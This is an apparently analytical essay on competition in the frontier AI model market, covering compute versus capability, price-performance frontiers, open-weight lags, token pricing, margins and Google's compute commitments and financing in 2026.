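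Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, but it labels both figures speculative. If these figures are right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute and got the weaker model. Even if xAI used only twice as much, it got less capability per operation than OpenAI did.

By renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, xAI has also moved compute from a developer that trails to one that leads.

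The start-up Thinking Machines entered further behind the frontier. Its Inkling-Small, released in July 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5, which was released 11 months earlier. New developers can apparently get within a year of the frontier, and xAI got within weeks of it. But no developer that entered after GPT-4's release has led on either index.

### How many developers offer the best value?

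Most customers do not need the top model, so counting only the leading developers understates how much choice customers have. The OECD instead measures competition with what it calls the AI Economic Frontier. A model is on the frontier in a given month if no other available model is at least as good for less money.

Suppose model A scores 60 and costs $10 per million tokens, model B scores 50 and costs $2, and model C scores 45 and costs $3. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is better and cheaper. If a new model then scores 55 and costs $2, B drops off the frontier. The scores measure quality as a weighted average of common benchmarks, and the prices are what developers charge for cloud access.

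The OECD found that the number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years. These developers include large technology companies and AI specialists from both the United States and China, and they typically stay on the frontier for only a few months. The wider market grew even faster. The OECD counted nine developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453.

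This is good evidence that customers with modest needs have many suppliers, but weaker evidence about the top of the market, because a small, cheap model can be on the frontier while being far from the best. Seven of the eight developers could be on the frontier only because their models are cheap.

Prices per token can also mislead, because some models use many more tokens than others. Gemini 4 Argon produced about 62,000 output tokens per task in September, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. If output cost $10 per million tokens for Argon and $20 for Astra, the output for each task would cost 62 cents with Argon and 54 cents with Astra.

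In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis's frontier, which is based on cost per task, included only three developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI had most of the places. Google had none despite its cheap TPUs, but Gemini 4 Neon appeared a day later at a cost per task about 17% below Carbon's. The difference between the OECD's count of eight developers and this count of three partly reflects different dates and tests, but it suggests that the OECD's count makes the market look somewhat more open than it is for long tasks.

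The cost-per-task frontier also changes quickly. In August, the programmer Simon Willison pointed to a chart on which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 for less than three cents a task, while models of similar quality cost ten times as much. By mid-November, no DeepSeek model was on the frontier, although the index had also changed.

### How do rivals catch up with less compute?

American export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to the best accelerators, and Chinese companies together held only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They have still matched American companies' models a few months after release, using far smaller training runs. The pairs below have nearly equal scores on the Capabilities Index.

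| Earlier model | Later DeepSeek model | Months between | Training compute, earlier ÷ later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | R1, updated version (May 2025) | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | V3.2 (December 2025) | 5 | 120 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | V4 Pro (April 2026) | 8 | 7 |

These ratios come from Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which are fairly reliable for DeepSeek but much less reliable for GPT-5 and Grok 4. The ratio of 120 probably reflects how xAI trained Grok 4 more than it reflects progress at DeepSeek.

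Algorithmic progress is researchers' term for the fall in the compute needed for a given result. It comes from better training methods, data and model designs. The table does not give a clean yearly rate of progress because it compares different companies, so a comparison within one company is safer. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with only about 5% more compute than the May version of R1, and it scored 4.5 points higher six months later. That is a rate of about nine points a year with almost no extra compute, compared with 14 points a year for the best models in the world.

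Algorithmic progress lets developers with less compute match last year's best models with relatively little of it, but it also lets those with more compute get more from their own chips. Whether the gap between them narrows depends largely on how fast new methods spread, and laboratories now publish less than they did before ChatGPT.

Distillation is a faster way to spread what a model can do. A developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The strong model's owner has already used a lot of compute to find good answers, so the follower needs much less to imitate them.

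Price does not stop a developer from training its model on answers from a rival's model. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $40 per million output tokens, so a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $200,000. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on answers from OpenAI's models. Leading developers forbid the practice and often hide a model's detailed reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training.

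Distillation helps a follower get close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake it, since the follower can copy only what the leader's model already does. Distillation still matters for market power because, in Sutton's theory, outspending rivals pays only if they cannot soon copy the result.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run it. One way to measure the model's lag is to find when a model of any kind first reached its score. The table does this for some of the strongest open-weight models of their time, using Epoch AI's scores.

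| Open-weight model | Released | Score | First model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 140 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
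| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

The lag was about four months when last measured and has mostly been between three and eight months, with no steady trend. Because it counts from public releases, it understates the lag behind the best model inside an American laboratory.

Other measures make the gap look larger. In June 2026, the best open-weight models scored 44 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 56 for the best model then available and 60 for Claude Fable 5, which was temporarily unavailable. Benchmarks may also overstate the followers' performance, because developers can train models for well-known tests. The newest version of the Intelligence Index guards against this by giving 60% of the weight to questions that are private or have hidden answers.

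Small open-weight models have also improved. Willison noted in August that a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 scored level with GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI had released the month before. Some people could run a model of that size on a good home computer, without renting computing power from a hyperscaler.

The companies behind popular open-weight models have changed too. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads, including 9.6% for DeepSeek, and American developers for 15.8%. Individual users and online communities, many of whom adapt other developers' models, accounted for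 more than half.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers counts the same as a student who tries it for an afternoon. Still, the figures show that Google's early lead in open models did not last, even though it had the most compute.

### What might hide a stronger link?

Five developers are too few for a reliable correlation. The three that have led also had the most compute at the end of 2025, ahead of Meta and xAI, but picking three leaders from the five at random would give the same result one time in ten. Anthropic's compute was also so close to Meta's that their order could be wrong.

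Training compute would be a better measure than a company's total compute, but developers of closed models rarely disclose it. Epoch AI has little data on their training runs after early 2025. Even an exact figure for the final training run would leave out experiments, where a large fleet of chips may help most. Google could have used its chips for experiments throughout 2024 and seen the results only with Gemini 2.5.

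The rankings also leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI's data lists one from Google, a system called AI co-mathematician, from May 2026. Google ranked seventh in early September, but it and its rivals may have had much stronger models that they had not released. Only released models count for competition today, since customers cannot buy the others, but an unreleased model can help its developer build the next one.

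The effect of compute is difficult to separate from the effect of talent. After Llama 4, Mark Zuckerberg offered researchers enormous pay packages, which Meta would hardly have needed to do if chips alone were enough to make good models. But he also promised them "industry-leading levels of compute", which good researchers want for their experiments. A company with more chips may therefore attract better researchers, and a simple comparison of developers' compute and models would then overstate the effect of the chips themselves.

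A good model can also lead to more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, largely because customers wanted its models for coding. Its spending on compute then reportedly doubled, from about $3 billion a quarter to $6 billion. Anthropic had good models before it acquired much of its compute, so if it ends 2026 with both the best model and one of the largest supplies of chips, the chips will not fully explain the model's quality.

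## Do prices, profits and switching show market power?

Model makers seem to have some market power over their newest models, at least for a while. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was nearly seven times what it spent on serving customers. Developers kept buying mostly closed models in 2025, although open-weight models with similar scores cost about 90% less. But the price of a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. Google charges less for Gemini than its main rivals charge for their best models, and its wide margins are in its cloud business.

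### What has happened to token prices?

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from OpenRouter, an online marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, to track the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell a thousandfold in two years, halving about every ten weeks. The price of matching o1, an early reasoning model, fell at least as fast.

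Other measures show prices falling more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, halving every seven or eight months. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell by nearly 80% in 27 months, halving about once a year. The figures differ partly because the steepest one tracks the cheapest model that is good enough, even if hardly anyone uses it.

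The average prices OpenRouter's users paid barely changed during 2025. They paid about $1 per million input tokens (the text they sent) and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens (the text the model wrote). The median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they got better models for about the same money.

Du finds that prices began falling faster in May 2024 and attributes this to competition rather than technology. The statistical test used to date the change can show that the trend shifted, but not why. Du's explanation is more plausible because market concentration also fell. In Du's data, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index dropped from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to a market going from two equal-sized firms to five.

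### How much does the best model cost?

The table gives list prices per million tokens from Google Cloud's price list, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). The DeepSeek prices come from a less authoritative buyers' guide, *Gemini 3.1 Pro API Cost*.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
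| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, from 1 December 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, until 30 November | $2 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's everyday model | $2 | $10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, open-weight, mid-2026 | $0.44 | $0.87 |

The price of the best model has not fallen steadily, as the price of a fixed level of quality has. OpenAI charges $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.3, an older model. It charged $50 for GPT-6 Astra, then cut the price to $40 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures exclude the more expensive Pro versions of some earlier models. Anthropic's top price has come down. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at its June release, which Anthropic described as less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted model from April. Fable 5.1 kept that price, according to Axios' *Anthropic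 releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and the price fell by a fifth with Fable 5.2.

OpenAI made the same price cut eight days after Anthropic. Willison points out that the two companies' previous top models had also cost the same. Ordinary competition is the more likely explanation, because both prices fell within days of each other and each cut came with a better model. But identical prices can also be a sign that two firms are avoiding a price war, since neither gains by undercutting a rival that will match it at once.

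Google's prices, by contrast, effectively doubled on 1 December, when a promotion that had returned half of customers' spending as credits ended. Customers could avoid part of the increase by switching from Carbon to Gemini 4 Neon, which is slightly better and costs less than Carbon's full price. A customer who had been paying the promotional price for Carbon would then pay 50% more instead of twice as much.

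The cost of a finished job can fall much faster than the price of a token. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The 20% price cut explains only a small part of that saving. The rest must have come mainly from using fewer tokens and from a larger discount on text the model has already processed. But the newer model can also cost more. When Willison asked each model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 12 cents at a high effort setting, compared with 18 cents for GPT-6 Astra, but 89 cents at the maximum setting, compared with 63.

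### How readily do customers switch?

OpenRouter's users switch models quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most popular models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of tokens that month, about 30% in September and none in February, when none had been released. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. Anthropic's share reached about 50% early in the year, and Google's passed 40% by midyear.

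Much of this turnover, however, happens within one company's range of models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost very little. Google's launch of Gemini 2.0 Flash earlier that month seemed to add new use rather than take it from other models. If customers replace an old Claude with a new Claude, Anthropic has some room to charge more than its rivals. Fradkin (2025) reached a similar conclusion about developers' pricing power in *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study of the same marketplace.

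Use of AI models on OpenRouter is more concentrated within particular kinds of work than overall, because different developers lead in each. The concentration index is between 3,000 and 5,000 in programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 in translation, but much lower for all uses together. Demirer and colleagues caution that these categories are not markets in the legal sense. A company that needs translation can switch to a general model fairly easily, so a developer's high share of translation is weaker evidence of market power than the index suggests.

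Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft, examined Microsoft Azure records from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. Yet most of those firms sent more than 90% of their tokens to a single model, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. The increase is even weaker evidence of switching between developers, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time. Many of the firms using several models may have used only OpenAI's.

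OpenRouter's data have the opposite bias, because the service is designed to make switching easy and its customers are mostly app developers and start-ups. A bank that has spent a year testing Claude for its own procedures would probably switch more slowly.

These data end in 2025, and the market has changed a lot since. Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, an interview with the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, puts spending on generative AI outside China at an estimated $110 billion in the year to June 2026. Judging from its 2025 total and reported growth, Anthropic's revenue over the same period was nearly $20 billion, or about 18% of that spending. OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month in March, according to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026), so its share was probably similar. These shares are rough, partly because the total includes purchases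 from companies like Cursor, a maker of coding tools that resells other developers' models. They also combine consumers and businesses. But neither company was close to receiving most of the spending.

Many of Anthropic's business customers can leave at short notice. Business customers that pay by usage provided about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. By June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than three months' revenue at the second quarter's rate. A seller whose customers had no alternative would not need to offer such discounts, though the contracts will make switching harder for customers who sign them.

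### How sensitive are customers to price?

Demirer and colleagues estimated how sensitive buyers are to price by comparing providers that run the same open-weight model, so differences in model quality cannot explain why one provider sells more tokens than another. They controlled for speed, delay, the provider, and everything that affected a given model on a given day. They estimated a price elasticity of 1.11, meaning that a provider that cut its price by 10% sold about 11% more tokens.

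Using this number to measure market power would be a mistake. A company that sets its price to maximise profit has a Lerner index equal to 1 divided by the elasticity of demand for its own product. With an elasticity of 1.11, the index would be 0.90, so price would be about ten times marginal cost. That is very implausible when more than 20 companies offer some of these models. The estimate captures how customers respond within days, and they probably respond more strongly over months. Some of the response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which often chooses the provider for customers, partly by price.

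The method also can't estimate an elasticity for Claude, GPT or Gemini, because they are closed models, which usually cost the same from every seller and rarely change price. Closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models.

The premium customers pay for closed models is better evidence. Open-weight models that had the same benchmark score and were similar in other measured ways were 87% cheaper. Yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% to 45% by August 2025, then was back to 25% in December. If hosts of open-weight models sell close to cost, and a closed model with the same score costs as much to run, the closed model's Lerner index is about 0.87. Closed models may cost more to run, which would lower the figure. They may also be better in ways that benchmarks don't measure, or come with support and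 legal assurances that businesses value. These advantages would explain why customers pay the premium, but wouldn't reduce the margin.

### Where does the profit settle?

Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.12 billion on revenue of $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A year earlier, it made $3.59 billion on about half as much revenue. Roughly 48 cents of each additional dollar of revenue became operating profit.

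| Stage | Company and period | What the margin leaves out | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, late 2025 | Research and overheads | about 75% |
| Cloud | Google Cloud, third quarter of 2026 | Alphabet's shared AI research | 36% |
| Cloud | Google Cloud, third quarter of 2025 | Alphabet's shared AI research | 24% |
| Models | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Everything except the cost of serving tokens | 85% |
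| Models | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Everything except serving and research compute | 26% |

These margins are not directly comparable. For example, Google Cloud's accounts leave out most of the cost of developing Gemini. Rijo reports that Alphabet's shared AI research cost $7.7 billion in the quarter, up 71% from a year earlier. Charging all of it to Google Cloud would cut the margin from 36% to about 11%, but Search also uses Gemini, so Google Cloud should bear only part of the cost.

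Google Cloud's revenue also includes storage, databases and chip rental. Google's models handle nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for outside customers. If those tokens earned an average of $1 per million, they would bring in about $4 billion a quarter, or 14% of Google Cloud's revenue. Gemini tokens are therefore probably not the main reason Google Cloud is so large, although selling them may still be very profitable.

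Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, against revenue of $16.28 billion. Compute took about 74% of revenue, much of it going to Amazon, Google and other suppliers, and the rest had to cover staff and everything else. (These figures imply that Anthropic's compute cost more in the first quarter than the $5.6 billion it reported for the second, so the half-year and quarterly figures probably don't count the same things.) In 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller, it lost more than $8 billion on nearly $4.6 billion of revenue.

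So far, most of the profit has gone to chip designers and cloud owners. Frontier developers earn a wide margin on each token, but they spend it on the next model, and most of that money goes to these suppliers. Google gains both by renting out compute and by keeping part of the margin that Nvidia would otherwise earn.

Investors expect developers to keep much more of their revenue in future. Peterson calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic would each need annual revenue of well over $1 trillion in ten years to justify their valuations in the spring of 2026, if a quarter of that revenue became free cash flow and investors wanted a 15% return. If 40% became free cash flow and investors wanted a 10% return, OpenAI would need $347 billion and Anthropic $386 billion. In the first case, about three quarters of the value comes from profits after the tenth year. A competitive market in tokens would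 not easily sustain such margins for so long. But investors may be wrong, or may be counting on other income, such as royalties on drugs that AI helps to discover, so valuations are weak evidence of market power today.

### Are the margins a sign of scarcity?

Companies can earn wide margins without market power when nobody can quickly produce more. Suppose a thousand small companies own all the accelerators and can together supply at most 100 units of compute, at a cost of $1 per unit. Customers would buy 150 units at $1, but only 100 at $3. The price settles at $3, so the Lerner index is 0.67, although no company controls the price.

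Google Cloud's margin rose during a shortage of this kind, so scarcity probably accounts for a good part of the increase. Google was also expanding quickly. TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, and the number of tokens Google's models processed for outside customers grew by 40%. A company holding back supply to keep prices up would be unlikely to expand like this, though outsiders can't tell whether Google could have expanded even faster. It will be easier to distinguish scarcity from market power when supply catches up with demand, because only the profits from scarcity should then shrink.

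A shortage can also raise marginal cost above average cost. Anthropic's average cost of serving tokens was about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If the next accelerator it could rent cost three times the average, serving another dollar's worth of tokens would cost 44 cents, and the Lerner index would be 0.56 instead of 0.85.

Research spending makes the index even harder to interpret, because research is a fixed cost that a developer has to keep paying to retain its customers. The 85% margin shows that Anthropic gains from selling one more token to an existing customer. The 26% is a better guide to whether it charges more than it needs to stay in business, though that figure is before salaries and other costs.

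### Is Google subsidising Gemini?

Google could easily afford to sell Gemini at a loss. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Search and related products brought in $63.35 billion, and Alphabet's operating profit was $40.58 billion. The company has openly put growth first in Search. Pichai described the plan for AI there as building a good experience, "followed by monetization".

Token prices are a better test than the free Gemini app, because they are not zero and rivals sell much the same thing. Until the end of November, Google charged a promotional price of $10 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon, a quarter of Fable 5.2's $40. Anthropic spends an average of 15% of revenue on serving tokens, which would be about $6 on a $40 price. If Carbon cost as much to run, Google was still charging more than its marginal cost, and cheaper TPUs would have widened the gap. But if accelerators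 are so scarce that they could earn three times their usual rent elsewhere, the cost would be $18, and Google would have been giving up $8 per million tokens. Neon's price of $15 would also be below that cost, while Carbon's new price of $20 would be above it.

All of this assumes that the two models cost about the same to run, which nobody outside the companies knows. However, Google has undercut its rivals for longer than a single promotion. In mid-2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's input price was 60% below that of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Lower hardware costs explain some of this discount. Model quality may explain some too, since Google's models trailed its rivals' for much of the year. Google may also be subsidizing its prices over the long term.

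Google both supplies its rivals with computing power and competes with them, which creates a subtler danger called a margin squeeze. A company that sells an input to its rivals can charge so much for the input, and so little for its own finished product, that an equally efficient rival can't make a profit. If Anthropic, which rents TPUs, matched a price of $10, then on its average figures it could pay the $6 for serving tokens, but not the $24 that it spends on research compute for every $40 of revenue. A rival facing a low Gemini price can therefore serve its current customers profitably, but may be unable to pay for its next model. Anthropic has avoided that problem because many customers will pay four times Carbon's promotional price for Claude.

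Predation means selling below cost to drive rivals out or stop them from investing, then raising prices to recover the losses. Low token prices alone are not enough to tell predation from competition, because both benefit customers at first. Under competition, price cuts follow cost cuts, rivals remain, and prices stay low because any company that raises them loses business. Under predation, a company would charge less than the same chips could earn elsewhere, rivals would leave or cut research, and the company would then raise prices without attracting new competitors.

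By early December 2026, only the price rise had clearly happened. OpenAI and Anthropic had released better models at lower prices around the time of Google's promotion, possibly in response to it. They were also spending far more than Google's discount could explain. Peterson cites a report that OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it generates between 2026 and 2030, so its investors are also funding a subsidy.

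Google plans to raise prices again on 1 January 2027, doubling what it charges for three of its Flash models. If competition is working, customers who object to the increase will switch to GPT-6.2 Sol or an open-weight model, and Google will have to win them back. If they accept the higher prices instead, Google has more pricing power than its discounts suggest.

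## How long can a lead in compute last?

A company that stops buying accelerators can lose its lead in compute within a year or two, because other companies keep buying. At the end of 2025, Google owned 25% of the world's AI compute. If the world's stock doubled every year and Google bought nothing, its share would fall to 12.5% after one year and about 6% after two, even if all its chips still worked. To keep its share, Google has to buy about a quarter of all new accelerators every year.

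### How fast does a share shrink?

The world's stock of AI compute has been growing faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Growth may have slowed a little since then. If shipments keep rising 2.5-fold a year, chip designers will ship about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would multiply the stock by about 2.65 over the year.

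| Yearly growth of the world's stock | Share after one year without buying | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 20% | 16% |
| 2-fold | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 2.65-fold | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| 3.3-fold | 7.6% | 2.3% |

Google has not stopped buying, of course. If a company has a share s of the stock and buys a share b of the new chips, and the stock grows by a factor g, its share a year later is

(s + b × (g − 1)) / g

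If total compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, buying 15% of the new chips would reduce Google's share from 25% to 18%, while buying 40% would raise it to about 35%. Fast growth shrinks an old lead, but it also lets a company with enough money and chip supply build a new one quickly. If total compute grows only 1.25-fold, buying the same percentages of new chips would leave Google with 23% or 28%. A lead in compute is therefore most likely to last if growth slows while one company is ahead.

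### How long do accelerators stay useful?

Buyers move to new chips quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the new B300 already brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100 brought in less than a tenth. But these figures cover only sales, and owners can keep running their old chips for years.

Google seems to expect its servers to last about five years or more. In its second-quarter filing, Alphabet (2026) reported $13.6 billion of depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its life, for the first six months of the year. Over that period, it held servers and network equipment that had cost about $135 billion on average. Even if all the depreciation were for this equipment, writing off its full cost at that rate would take about five years.

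How long an old chip stays in use also depends on whether power or new chips are scarce. Suppose new chips do three times as much computing per watt as the ones installed at a site. If the owner can't get more power, replacing the old chips while they still work would triple the site's output. If the owner has spare power but can't get enough new chips, it should keep the old ones running.

The lifespan of chips makes little difference to market shares while growth is fast. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, those more than two years old make up only 9% of it, even if nobody scraps any. Lifespan makes a big difference to profits, though. If Google spends $200 billion in a year, 60% of it on servers that last five years and the rest on buildings that last 20, its yearly depreciation rises by $28 billion. If the servers last only three years, it rises by $44 billion.

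Much of this cost has not yet reduced Alphabet's profits. At the end of June, the company had $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service, which it does not depreciate until they are ready to use.

### What can a company reserve in advance?

An accelerator bought in 2026 will be outdated by 2029, but a company that reserves factory capacity for 2029 can get that year's chips. Reservations can therefore preserve a lead that chips alone cannot. At the end of June, Alphabet had $707.0 billion of commitments under contracts with more than a year to run. Most of this was for agreements to secure future production capacity, which Alphabet expects to fulfil by 2030. While packaging and memory are scarce, rivals cannot use the capacity reserved for Google.

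Google's rivals have also committed to future purchases. A Wall Street Journal analysis, reported in 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), found $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments at nine technology companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, which supply chips to Google's competitors. According to the article, these agreements could become a heavy burden if demand for AI disappoints.

Sites and power connections stay useful much longer than chips, so a building with a good grid connection can house several generations of accelerators. Google's energy contracts last up to 26 years, and most require it to pay for a minimum amount of electricity even if it uses less. In March 2026 it bought Intersect, a renewable energy developer, for $5.9 billion.

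Google also promises to cover some other companies' data-centre leases if those companies fail to pay. It can then take over the lease and use the site or rent it out. A slump that bankrupted a smaller company could therefore give Google more capacity, though at a large cost.

But a newcomer can still find sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026, although xAI was founded only in 2023.

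### What do the $1.08 trillion of commitments cover?

Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, describes a purchase commitment as a contract to buy something later, which stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet's filing for September lists $1.08 trillion of commitments. The same article gives these amounts:

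| Commitment at the end of September 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | $924.4 billion |
| Data-centre and energy leases that had not started | $130.5 billion |
| Backstops and guarantees for other companies | $98.5 billion |

These add up to $1.15 trillion, and the first two to $1.05 trillion, so neither sum matches the headline. The June filing suggests why, because it gave both a total of $707.0 billion for contracts with more than a year to run and a total of $811.0 billion that included short-term orders. The $924.4 billion is probably the September figure for the first total, and the $1.08 trillion is probably the figure for the second. If so, the $1.08 trillion leaves out leases that have not started, and adding them would bring the total to about $1.21 trillion.

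Google's purchase commitments cover content licences and parts for products it sells, including its TPU systems, as well as compute for its own use. Its backlog of signed customer contracts was worth $567.7 billion in September, about half as much as those commitments.

Google's commitments have grown nearly eightfold in a year, according to a Bloomberg count reported in 凤凰网's *3万亿美元！五大科技巨头集体为AI押上“天文账单* (2026). *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from the same count that Google has promised more than Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle. Google accounts for about a third of the five companies' total of roughly $3.2 trillion, close to its share of their combined compute at the end of 2025, which was about 35%. The companies count commitments differently, but this comparison gives little reason to expect Google to pull far ahead of the other four.

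### How is Google paying?

Alphabet plans capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). It spent $51.4 billion of that in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its free cash flow, the cash the business generates minus capital spending, has been negative since the spring.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
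|---|---|---|---|
| First | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Second | $39.1 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Third | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Over the nine months, Alphabet's capital spending exceeded its cash from operations by only about $5 billion. Yet it raised about $142 billion from investors, $80 billion from bonds and $62 billion from shares. Some of this money paid for shares in Anthropic and for acquisitions, including $29.5 billion for the security company Wiz. But Alphabet had $242.5 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it was raising money well before it ran short.

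Alphabet had received $49.6 billion in new share capital by the end of June, less than some reports suggest. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, says it raised $84.8 billion that month. Alphabet had also arranged to sell up to $40 billion of shares gradually, mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, but had not sold any by then. It sold another $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter.

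Alphabet will need much more outside money in 2027. Gerut reports that capital spending is expected to reach $300 billion that year. If cash from operations stayed at its 2026 rate of about $170 billion a year, the gap would be $130 billion. Alphabet's existing cash could cover that gap for nearly two years, as long as Search keeps bringing in money. Search's revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third.

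### How do Google's rivals raise money?

Google can borrow much more cheaply than Anthropic. The dollar bonds it sold in early 2026 pay an average of 4.8% a year, while the notes that Anthropic can use to pay Broadcom normally carry 9%. For $100 of chips paid off in equal instalments over five years, the yearly payment is $23.00 at 4.8% and $25.70 at 9%. Anthropic would therefore pay about 12% more for the same hardware, a handicap much smaller than the estimated 40% saving from using TPUs.

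OpenAI relies partly on Nvidia's support. Parekh reports that in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, which will use only Nvidia's chips. Credit like this helps a developer expand before it has the money, but also makes it more dependent on one supplier. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year in rent if neither side cancels.

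In late October, investors turned against heavy spending on AI. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links a sharp fall in technology shares to fears about five companies' plans to spend up to $828 billion in 2026. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% to $283.82 on 29 October (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026). Alphabet had sold shares of the same class for about $355 in June, so at the lower price it would have to issue 25% more shares to raise the same amount.

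SpaceX seems to have lost value even before October. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its investments in the third quarter, which an analyst quoted by Gerut attributes to its stake in SpaceX. A lower share price makes it more expensive for SpaceX to raise money for new data centres.

Anthropic published its prospectus three days before Alphabet's shares fell, so it has to sell its shares to more nervous investors. It does not need the money urgently, because its $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments is nearly twice the roughly $72 billion due under its compute commitments in the year to September 2027. After that, it will depend more on revenue and new investors.

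The effect on OpenAI is the hardest to judge. It expects to spend far more cash than it brings in until 2030, so it would suffer more than Google if investors and suppliers became less generous. Nvidia's credit support protects OpenAI only while Nvidia is willing and able to provide it.

A long slump would probably strengthen Google's position in compute, even though its own shares have fallen, because Search gives it cash that its rivals lack. But Google could also lose a lot of expected income if Anthropic could no longer raise money, since Anthropic's contract accounts for about a fifth of Google Cloud's backlog.

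### Could AI research lock in the leader?

If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a developer can use compute in place of staff. With twice as many chips, it could run twice as many of these systems. They would find better methods that let each chip do more, and rivals could not catch up simply by hiring people. A lead in compute might then grow by itself even as the chips aged.

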